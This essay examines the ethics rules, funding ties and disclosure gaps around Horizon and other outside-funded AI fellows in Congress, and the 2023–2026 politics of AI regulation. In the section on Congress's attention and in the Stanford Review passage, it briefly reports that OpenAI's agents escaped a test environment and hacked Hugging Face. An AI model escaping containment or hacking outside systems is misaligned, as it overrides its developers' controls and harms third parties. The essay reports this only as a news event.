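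The personal ties were closer than the financial ones. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held one of four seats on Anthropic's board, and Jason Matheny of RAND sat on its trust. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, who still directed its AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president and had once been the roommate of Anthropic's chief executive. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee" and said it had reviewed his seat for conflicts. Levine told Politico it was wrong to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or the groups it supported.

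Several of these ties have since changed. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. The former chief executive left Open Philanthropy and by early 2025 was working at Anthropic, so that overlap became ordinary employment. Moskovitz's stake is harder to follow because no rule on fellowships requires a program's donors to report what they own. If he has kept the stake, it is presumably worth many times what he paid, and his financial interest would be larger in 2026 than when Politico wrote about it. Even then, people dispute whether licensing would help Anthropic, so the link between a fellow's work and Moskovitz's wealth depends on several uncertain steps.

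The link to the funder's cause is more direct. Open Philanthropy openly wanted policymakers to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, and it said in 2021 that it wanted fellows who shared its priorities. People disagree over whether a cause should count as a conflict of interest at all. If it does, the rule would cover far more than Horizon. In 2014 and 2015, a fellow sponsored by IEEE-USA worked in Senator Bob Casey's office on a bill to put charging stations and other clean-fuel infrastructure along interstate highways. He had applied partly out of concern about climate change, and IEEE-USA's published energy recommendations favored similar measures. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* concluded that the fellowship seemed to violate Senate rules. Many people would instead see an engineer working on an engineering question he cared about.

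Stretton had already answered the objection that there is no reason to take a fellow with deep knowledge of a field if the fellow cannot work on it. During the pandemic, he told a House committee on modernizing Congress that the programs exist to educate fellows, not "to provide free labor for congressional offices." In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, he said harm comes when someone funds a position to push a policy perspective or to build relationships for later advocacy. POGO's own fellows signed an agreement not to work on anything that would directly or indirectly benefit POGO, and some had to sell assets or withdraw from particular work. He said these requirements had not been an undue burden.

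Stretton's rule is consistent, but it would restrict Horizon much more than POGO. A POGO fellow kept away from POGO's concerns can still work on most of a committee's business. Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of AI, so a fellow barred from AI policy would have little reason to be there. Accepting the rule in full probably means concluding that a funder with views on AI policy should not sponsor AI fellows in Congress. Anyone who finds that too strict needs another way to tell acceptable causes from unacceptable ones. Intent is the obvious test, but it is hard to prove.

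Politico gave less attention to fellows' next jobs, which may be the interest most likely to affect their daily judgment. Travis Moore of TechCongress told Bordelon that two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third can. The rest have to find an employer while still working for a senator or a committee. For an AI specialist in 2023, the likely employers included AI companies and think tanks such as RAND and CSET, which had taken large grants from Open Philanthropy. Horizon's staff also help fellows look for permanent work. Without being told to, a fellow could reasonably want to stay on good terms with the people who fund the field. There is no direct evidence that this changed any fellow's advice, and it is hard to see what such evidence would look like.

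### What allows the outside pay

Politico was wrong to cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 for fellows on Capitol Hill, because the law's definition of "Federal agency" does not include House and Senate offices. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States*, covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and several other named bodies. Those in the legislative branch include the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal personnel policy, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office does not look much like the agencies listed. OPM's regulations, in the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), repeat the statutory list without adding to it.

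The Act does cover agencies, but its conditions suit a professor on loan better than a new fellow. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to offer professional, research, educational or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The host agency checks the nonprofit's bylaws and tax status and certifies it. The person on loan must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the lending organization. An assignment can last two years, with two more if everyone agrees. It requires a written agreement between the fellow, the agency and the lending organization.

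Horizon's fellows hold fixed-term positions, and many would have been new to the organization when their placements began. Someone who had already spent a year on a think tank's staff might qualify under the Act more easily. *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, OPM guidance preserved in a 2008 archive copy, adds that agencies should not use the program to help people change careers or offer permanent jobs to those on loan. Horizon hopes its fellows will move into permanent public service, which is close to the opposite. Politico did not report which of the agency fellows came in under the Act, and agencies can take on fellows in other ways, so these differences raise a question about whether the fellowships fit the program but are not evidence of a violation.

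Both chambers of Congress ban "unofficial office accounts," meaning private money, goods or services that support official work, but they make an exception for some fellowships. According to a 1990 House Ethics Committee letter, the commission behind the House's 1977 ban concluded that private corporations and other outsiders should not pay for the House's official business, and it called for a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. The House allows fellowships that mainly benefit the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. The Senate also requires that the benefit be primarily educational.

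The programs' main public argument is that Congress lacks technical staff and fellows fill the gap. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that offices were underfunded and that outside fellowships were an "essential pathway" for recruiting and training experts. But filling that gap mostly benefits the office, and the legal exception depends on the benefit going mainly to the fellow, so the argument is a weak legal defense. In practice the test seldom causes trouble, because the Senate lets the supervising senator decide whether a program is educational, and a senator who wants a fellow is unlikely to decide that it is not.

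The limits on a fellow's work differ by host.

| | Senate office | House office | Federal agency, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the fellow must avoid | Issues related to the interest of a company, individual or industry that provides most of the funding | Duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor or the fellow's other affiliations | Matters affecting the finances of the fellow, close family, employer or prospective employer |
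| Who decides first | The supervising senator | The member or committee | The fellow and the agency |
| Record of the outside pay | Forms giving source and amount, open to the public | No required filing | A written agreement, which the agency keeps |

### A fellow who drafts a licensing clause

Suppose that in 2023 a Horizon fellow in a senator's office drafts a clause requiring companies to get a license before building advanced AI. The Senate Ethics Committee's most detailed guidance on fellows is in its ethics manual (2003). When a single company, individual or industry provides most of a fellow's funding, the fellow may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. Horizon would be an "umbrella entity," so the committee would consider every source of the fellow's funding, which leads to Open Philanthropy and from there to Moskovitz and Tuna.

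The committee gives the example of a university professor who comes to the Senate on a foundation's money. The foundation's interests determine which work she must avoid, and might keep her off some committees. The committee also notes that most entities have "identifiable legislative interests." These need not be financial, so the Senate's guidance seems to cover a funder's cause as well as its profits. On a plain reading, the fellow should not be drafting the clause, and Stretton's rule is much closer to what the Senate already requires than the press coverage suggested.

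Horizon could reasonably argue that its grant was for general support, that Open Philanthropy did not dictate a position on the bill, and that a foundation's broad concern about a technology is not an interest in one clause. The committee judges fellowships case by case and advises offices to ask before a fellow starts. The supervising senator makes the first decision, and the committee does not normally interfere unless there is an actual conflict. Because the committee's advice is confidential, outsiders cannot find out whether Senator Blumenthal's office asked about its fellow and received approval or never asked.

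A separate problem is that a fellow who has left an AI company may still hold a stake in it. Under Rule 37.4, as it appears in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Conflicts of Interest*, staff may not knowingly use their position to advance a bill if a principal purpose is to further their own financial interest. The duty to sell substantial holdings applies to committee staff but not to staff in a senator's personal office. Fellows file a public financial report only if their pay reaches a threshold, which is $151,661 in the Senate Ethics Committee's *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). Horizon's base salary in 2023 was $105,000, well below even the 2021 threshold of $132,552. Fellows are also exempt from reporting individual stock trades, according to a Senate Ethics Committee guide for office administrators (2021). A fellow could therefore draft the clause without the public knowing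 about the stake.

The House rule is worded differently, and the answer may differ too. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), an office should not give a fellow duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsoring organization or anyone else with whom the fellow is affiliated. "Indirect" is broad, but the manual does not instruct offices to consider the funders behind an umbrella organization, and Horizon itself would gain nothing from a licensing law. The outcome depends on whether a Horizon fellow counts as affiliated with Open Philanthropy, which the manual does not settle. The committee also concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not House employees. Responsibility falls on the member. The enforcement cases in the manual's section on fellows concern volunteers, a consultant, an outside group's employee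 and a former chief of staff, but no fellow.

A funder could propose a clause in a bill without a fellow, because Senate rules let any outsider send research, memos or draft bill language to a senator's staff, as RAND's Jeff Alstott did when he circulated his licensing proposal. A fellowship adds a position inside the office, where the person weighing such drafts owes loyalty to the senator but may also be paid by the funder. The conflict rules apply to that position and not to ordinary outside persuasion.

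### The same fellow in an agency

A fellow might instead work at a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and help write a licensing regulation. The rules are then stricter, because two criminal statutes apply, but they cover fewer kinds of interest. An American Bar Association article on the Act explains that the ethics rules apply equally to people an agency formally appoints and people it takes on loan. It also says that people on loan may only advise, and cannot sign documents or issue policy. The archived OPM guidance is more permissive, at least in allowing them to supervise federal employees. Under either source, the fellow could probably help write the regulation and leave a federal official to sign it.

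Section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code generally makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take a salary from an outside source for government work. Horizon's payments would appear to be such a salary, but they are lawful in this example because the Act allows the home organization to keep paying someone on loan. Section 209 does not apply to congressional staff, so it never barred fellowships in the Senate or House.

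Section 208 restricts what a fellow can work on. An executive branch employee may not participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or any organization with which they are negotiating for a job or have arranged one. A broad policy debate about AI is too general to count as a "particular matter," but a licensing rule for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models is probably narrow enough.

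Horizon is the fellow's employer, and a licensing rule would have no evident effect on its finances. Open Philanthropy is not the employer, so neither Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic nor the grantmaker's views on AI would disqualify the fellow. If the fellow owned part of OpenAI or was negotiating a job with Anthropic, section 208 would apply and the fellow would normally have to step aside. Executive branch regulations also ask employees to avoid matters in which a recent employer is a party, which can affect work on a contract or an investigation but has little effect on work on an industry-wide rule. For agency fellows, the law covers a fellow's own financial interests and job negotiations quite well, but it mostly does not cover the donor's investments or the donor's cause, which Politico's sources complained about.

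The Senate's rules are also weak on later jobs. According to the Senate Ethics Committee, staff members who are considering a job offer must tell their supervising senator and withdraw from work involving that employer. Before that point, the committee allows the "widest discretion," though staff may not trade official action for a promise of work. After leaving, someone on a Horizon fellow's pay would face a one-year limit on lobbying the former office, but only if they became a lobbyist or joined an organization that has lobbyists. No limit applies to behind-the-scenes work. Stretton proposed a one-year ban on lobbying by former House fellows as well. Neither the Senate limit nor Stretton's ban would cover someone who only hopes for an offer.

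### A bank's fellow on the Banking Committee

Stretton's comparison is the case the existing rules handle best. If one bank paid the whole salary of a fellow on the Senate Banking Committee, the fellow could not work on issues related to the interests of the bank or its industry. That would leave little of the committee's business, and under the manual a funder's interests can rule out a committee entirely. The House committee's closest example is somewhat more lenient. A scientist paid by a drug company may join the Science Committee for a year, provided she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The general House rule that this example illustrates is stricter, because it also covers indirect benefit.

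Conflicts are harder to judge when a program pools money from several sources. The Senate's firm prohibition applies to fellows "primarily funded" by a single company, individual or industry, so it would not cover fellows whose program gets 35% of its budget from banks and the rest from foundations and individuals. The committee would still consider every source, but it would have to judge appearances without a fixed rule. The AAAS AI cohort was in this position, with about 35% of its money coming from AI companies. Horizon's early fellows look worse by the "primarily funded" test because one couple's money paid for nearly everything, even though that couple had a much smaller financial stake in the outcome than the AI companies did.

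In 2015 Senator Lamar Alexander led a successful effort to exempt the Energy Department's laboratories from a law on technology spending. At the time, a fellow in his office was receiving a $168,000 salary from the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Alexander chaired the subcommittee that decides the laboratory's funding, and according to POGO, the contractor had kept at least one fellow in his office every year since 2006. POGO did not show that the fellow worked on the exemption, but called the arrangement an apparent conflict and a potential violation.

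The American Nuclear Society, which lobbies for nuclear power, paid a fellow on the Senate energy committee $60,000. The fellow worked on a 2016 energy bill that the society publicly endorsed, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name when the bill passed the Senate. The society told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that it keeps an "arms-length relationship" with its fellows. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* concluded that his work appeared to break Senate ethics rules.

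### What the public can see

Skaggs's demand for disclosure has a basis in Senate rules, but his suspicion of deliberate masking is harder to support, because Horizon listed its fellows online and Open Philanthropy acknowledged funding them. Rule 41 of the *Senate Code of Official Conduct* requires anyone who works full time for a Senate office for more than 90 days on outside pay to agree in writing to follow the code. If a fellow stays more than four weeks, the supervisor must report at the start, every quarter and at the end who pays the fellow and how much. The House has no equivalent, and Stretton testified that it keeps no records on fellows.

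Even a correctly completed Senate form may not resolve Skaggs's concern, because a Horizon fellow could truthfully name Horizon and leave out Open Philanthropy. The ethics committee is supposed to consider who is behind an umbrella organization when it assesses a conflict, but no rule requires the organization to publish its own donors. POGO found the same gap in 2018 at the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies. The institute's fellows correctly named it as the source of their pay, but readers of the forms would not have learned that its sponsors included Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. Fellows paid by Skaggs's hypothetical AIPAC foundation could also name the foundation without revealing its donors.

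Many fellows filed nothing. POGO compared the Senate's forms with AAAS's public directory, which listed 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018, and found only 30% of those fellows had filed both required forms. Among APSA's 89 fellows, the figure was 26%. About 14% of the 442 reports filed from April 2016 to July 2018 left out the source of the fellow's pay, the main thing the form is meant to record. For earlier years, POGO's first investigation found the source missing from about 27% of 2,014 forms, but its later work gives about 16% for the same period, probably because the later count covers only the supervisors' reports. POGO thought many offices did not know the rules.

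Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to go to the Senate Office of Public Records in person. Stretton asked Congress to put them online, extend the requirement to the House, train offices and enforce the existing rules. He also asked that sponsors disclose more about their fellows. Most of these changes would have helped reporters in 2023 far more than a new definition of conflict. But they would not have revealed Open Philanthropy's role unless the forms also had to name the original donor, an issue Stretton had raised in the same testimony.

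The rules have changed very little since the Politico reports. As of June 2026, OPM's regulations on loaned staff had not been amended since 2012. The House committee's manual is still the 2022 edition. The Senate's 2026 training repeats the requirement that a fellowship be "primarily for the educational benefit" of the fellow. The Senate does extend its conflict rules to other subjects, and the training covers a ban on staff using prediction markets. Only two of the 68 slides mention fellows, one on the educational requirement and one on financial reports for the highly paid. Neither covers the ban on working on a main funder's issues or the supervisor's quarterly report. POGO had complained in 2016 that the Senate's training left out the reporting rule.

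## The charge that funders steered AI policy toward long-term risk

Some critics worried more that the money was changing what Congress focused on than that the public didn't know who paid the fellows. The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian made this case in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, had attended the closed Senate forum on AI that September. Venkatasubramanian, of Brown University, had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

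Their remarks add up to an argument that neither laid out step by step. Congress rarely legislates on technology and soon moves on. Venkatasubramanian said advocates felt that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention." In 2023 a single network had money, people in the right offices and a consistent message that future AI might cause a catastrophe. Rules on bias, misinformation, privacy and copyright dealt with harms that had already happened, and would have constrained products that companies were already selling. If Congress used its one chance to address catastrophe, those rules would be put off, perhaps for years.

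On this account, a senator with a full-time adviser on catastrophic risk and nobody on staff who studies discrimination will probably hear more about catastrophe, even if nobody lies or takes orders from a donor. Raji called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and expected it to lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

### Congress's attention and who competed for it

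The "one shot" prediction turned out to be too pessimistic. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that two representatives released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models in June 2026, and that legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year. Interest rose again after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) describes how a bipartisan group of House members was pressing the chamber's leaders to act by September.

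Those members wrote of a "singular opportunity," so people in Congress still think a chance to legislate can be lost. They may be right, because interest can return many times without producing a law, and floor time and Senate votes are scarcer than hearings. An issue could miss its chance if it is left out of the one package that can pass. Venkatasubramanian's worry seems reasonable in that narrower form.

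The claim that one network filled the agenda is harder to defend. Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were very large, but companies also lobby Congress directly. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, according to Transformer, though not all of that was for AI. People who cared most about present harms had money and access too. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to work on current harms. Raji still thought the network outmatched her side, saying, "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology."

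The network was probably less uniform than that. CSET said that some of its researchers stressed present harms, and Open Philanthropy said many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Some people who do share that concern doubt that Horizon helps their cause. In a thread in *Samin's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that a donor focused on extinction risk could reasonably think Horizon's kind of policy expertise had little to do with the donor's goals, or even worked against them.

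Venkatasubramanian also thought effective altruists were smart to reach students early, because views formed then last a long time. A program that trains newcomers to policy and helps them get permanent jobs also exerts influence slowly, so comparing one year's lobbying budgets would miss its effect.

### Whether the two sets of concerns compete

RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, rejected the idea that its work distracted lawmakers. He told Bordelon that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks while considering other effects of AI. A think tank can do both by hiring one person for each subject. It is less clear that a committee with a few hearing days can, and Hiday's reply does not show whether lawmakers were distracted.

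Philosophers have pointed out that the distraction argument also needs evidence at each step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version into the premises that talk of extinction raises hype and investment, and that this draws effort away from present harms. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype, and that more hype need not mean less work on bias. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

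In the best experimental test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they judged how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they answered all three questions.

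The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

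This is fairly good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't crowd out people's other worries. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, where staff time and the committee calendar matter more than how many worries a person can hold. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

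Biden's executive order of October 2023, for which RAND staff sent drafts, is the document the network most visibly influenced. It set reporting rules for powerful models but also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, so in this case attention to long-term risks did not exclude more immediate ones.

Rules on bias were later passed over, though for a different reason. In March 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a framework with seven priorities, among them child protection, copyright, free speech and the preemption of state AI laws (a federal law overriding them). Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, notes that it leaves out algorithmic bias, transparency, environmental effects and all privacy except children's. She argues that the administration sees attempts to reduce bias as ideological interference. David Sacks, the venture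 capitalist who helped design the framework, had called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling." The list of priorities also omits catastrophic risk, but it does include one of the subjects Raji had worried about, copyright.

The concerns do compete when their supporters have to share a bill. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centers until Congress made AI safe, shared its economic gains and stopped it from raising electricity prices. Sanders talked at length about extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim called traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in this coalition because environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and more voters. Raji described nearly the opposite situation in 2023.

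Crowding-out could easily happen in a single Senate office, but there is little evidence that it happened to Congress as a whole.

### Whether licensing protects the leading companies

Raji also argued that licensing, the policy the network favored, would help the companies it had ties to. She said licenses would entrench existing monopolies because "there will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime." Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may do "risky" AI work would favor today's leading companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licenses.

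Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy argued the opposite. He wrote that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies with vast resources, giving an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and would not need a license.

The two sides seem to have different competitors in mind. Levine is right that a start-up that trains a small model, or builds an app on someone else's, stays below the threshold and gains a small advantage over the companies above it. Raji is right about a company that wants to rival OpenAI, which has to cross the threshold and pay for lawyers, tests and delays before it has much revenue, while OpenAI can spread the same costs over a large business. Some supporters of licensing, such as RAND's Jeff Alstott, also wanted to slow the spread of advanced systems for safety, and a license that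 anyone could easily get would do little to slow it.

Congress has not enacted such a license, so nobody can observe whom it would have protected. However, the spending of the companies and their investors since then can be examined.

### Who funded campaigns for and against AI rules

Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. It wants a single, light national framework to replace state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started Public First to back candidates who favor regulation (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, opposes federal preemption of state laws.

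| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Recipient's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm | $50 million | Leading the Future | Light national rules that replace state laws |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife | $25 million | Leading the Future | Same |
| Meta | $65 million announced | Meta's own two committees for state elections | At least one aims partly to counter state AI rules |
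| Anthropic | At least $40 million | Public First Action | Stricter oversight, no preemption |

Meta's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and the others come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

In 2023 the critics treated regulation as benefiting both OpenAI and Anthropic. Political donations do not fit that view, since Anthropic gave heavily to supporters of stricter rules while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its major investors gave heavily to opponents. OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity, a distinction that Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* does not accept. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that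 Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, mocked OpenAI for claiming to have supported bills it had lobbied against.

Some OpenAI employees disagreed with the company's president, Brockman. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores in a June 2026 congressional primary, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 in direct campaign donations from Anthropic's staff by the end of March 2026 and more than $300,000 from OpenAI's, with many of the largest OpenAI donors apparently working on safety.

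Neither Raji's theory nor Levine's explains all of this. Levine expected the richest companies to bear the burden of regulation, which would explain Meta's spending but not Anthropic's, unless Anthropic was acting from conviction. Raji's theory can explain Anthropic and perhaps Andreessen, who invests in many start-ups and has called a patchwork of state laws "a startup killer," though his firm also owns part of OpenAI. A larger problem is that these campaigns were about state laws and preemption rather than licenses. A company could gain from a federal license and still lose from fifty sets of state rules, so the donations are only indirect evidence about the 2023 dispute.

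A more recent episode somewhat supports Raji's argument. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government and the leading companies to coordinate on limiting the pace of AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea within hours, according to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. A limit that the leading companies negotiate among themselves might well keep them in the lead. But it would also slow their own products at an awkward time, since OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

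Some critics go further and call the companies' warnings marketing. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that companies using the warnings this way would not discourage employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees would not keep resigning so they can speak. This partly answers Venkatasubramanian, who summed up the network's message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." It does not answer Raji, because whether the warnings are sincere does not affect who can afford a license.

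Spending on fellows is also small compared with campaign spending. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Horizon spent $5.2 million in total in 2024, about a third of what Public First spent on Bores alone. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of them in safe seats.

The concealment that David Skaggs suspected in the fellowships is easier to show in super PAC funding. By April 2026, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Leading the Future disclosed its donors, but it also funds a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its own.

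### The new critics

In late 2025 conservatives took up the charge against Horizon but focused on export controls. On November 6 the Washington Examiner reported that some fellows had worked on policies that effective altruists favor, mainly limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included "supporting export controls," and another researched the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. The article also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for top chips, but it did not establish that the fellow had worked on the bill. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

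The article repeated Tim Stretton's 2023 complaint about the AI industry's staffers in Congress, but that complaint does not fit the new subject well. Export controls cost the chipmaker Nvidia sales, and the article cited Altman, a supposed beneficiary of the network in 2023, on the other side of the argument.

That same week Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist donors had financed with $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders in both parties recognized. Matthew Adelstein, a student who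 writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than the things billionaires talk about. The Zurich experiments support Adelstein's claim and make it less likely that the money had created the public's distrust, at least by 2024.

In April 2026 The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, made almost the reverse of the 2023 charge. Raji had feared that talk of extinction would keep present harms off the agenda. The Dossier accused the same network of using a present harm, child safety, to disguise the extinction agenda, as a "Trojan horse" to get state legislatures to regulate AI. Sacks shared its reporting, and one of his posts drew more than 21 million views. By then he was also backing a political group that planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes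 shape as cash piles up*.

Senior officials joined in that September. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the attacks as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they became law. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families."

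In October 2026 The Stanford Review alleged that an effective altruist network had exploited the Hugging Face incident to win support for a slowdown. The article names political committees, research nonprofits, donors and staff at AI companies, but it does not mention Horizon or any placed fellow. Its evidence is largely old jobs, grants, romantic relationships and Effective Altruism Forum accounts, which show that many of these people know one another. The most specific item concerns an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a public warning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted the warning. He had clearly arranged the interview in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but this does not show that a network planned the campaign.

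The article also includes in this pattern Anthropic's donations to Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But Leading the Future, on the other side of the debate, had backed Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A donation from one side is therefore weak evidence of whose plan he was following.

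The critics of 2023 and those who came later both object to Dustin Moskovitz's money and the movement around it, but they want very different policies. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted more regulation of the products companies were already selling, and feared that Open Philanthropy's priorities would let the companies avoid it. Sacks wants very little regulation and objects to the network because it wants too much. He would probably oppose Raji's program as firmly as Open Philanthropy's, since he rejects laws against algorithmic discrimination outright. The Examiner and The Stanford Review did not propose policies of their own, and the Review conceded that a slowdown might reduce existential risk.

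Criticism from the left has continued separately. In October 2026 The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that the philosophy gives the very rich a moral excuse for amassing wealth and power, but was also unsympathetic to the White House's attack. That year an adviser to Sanders complained of the safety movement's "coziness around AI development" and wanted a firmer commitment to a pause.

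## The programs' claim that donors do not steer fellows

Critics on the left and the right mostly assumed that fellows would share, or at least serve, the views of whoever paid them. The people who run the programs reject that assumption, and Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon has given the most detailed response. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals," that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that fellows disagreed about whether AI threatens human survival. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and teaches none, and that a written fundraising policy keeps it independent of its donors. By this account, fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Open Philanthropy supported the account, even for the period when Horizon's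 founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy.

AAAS made the narrower claim that the companies had no say over the fellows in its AI cohort or their offices. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI told Bordelon that they had no part in the training either.

Travis Moore of TechCongress argued that fellows make Congress harder to steer because staff who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests." As a congressional aide, he once had to work out his boss's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable."

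Moore's argument is convincing about companies but less reassuring about a donor with a cause, because a fellow who can spot a company's exaggerations may still share the donor's view of what matters most.

### Who gets selected

Bordelon's best evidence of donor influence was a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, during recruitment for the second group of fellows. In it, Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts." It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share any particular worldview or affiliation. By October 2023 this language no longer appeared on Horizon's web page about the fellowship.

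Bordelon did not cite the organizers' public calls for applications, which were blunter. The 2021 call asked for alignment with the grantmaker's longtermist priorities. In the call for the second group, Open Philanthropy (2022) again listed alignment first among three things it would look for besides seniority, this time alignment with its "priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks." The organizers kept the requirement but removed the word "longtermist" from it and from a later passage on the need for people who could translate between communities.

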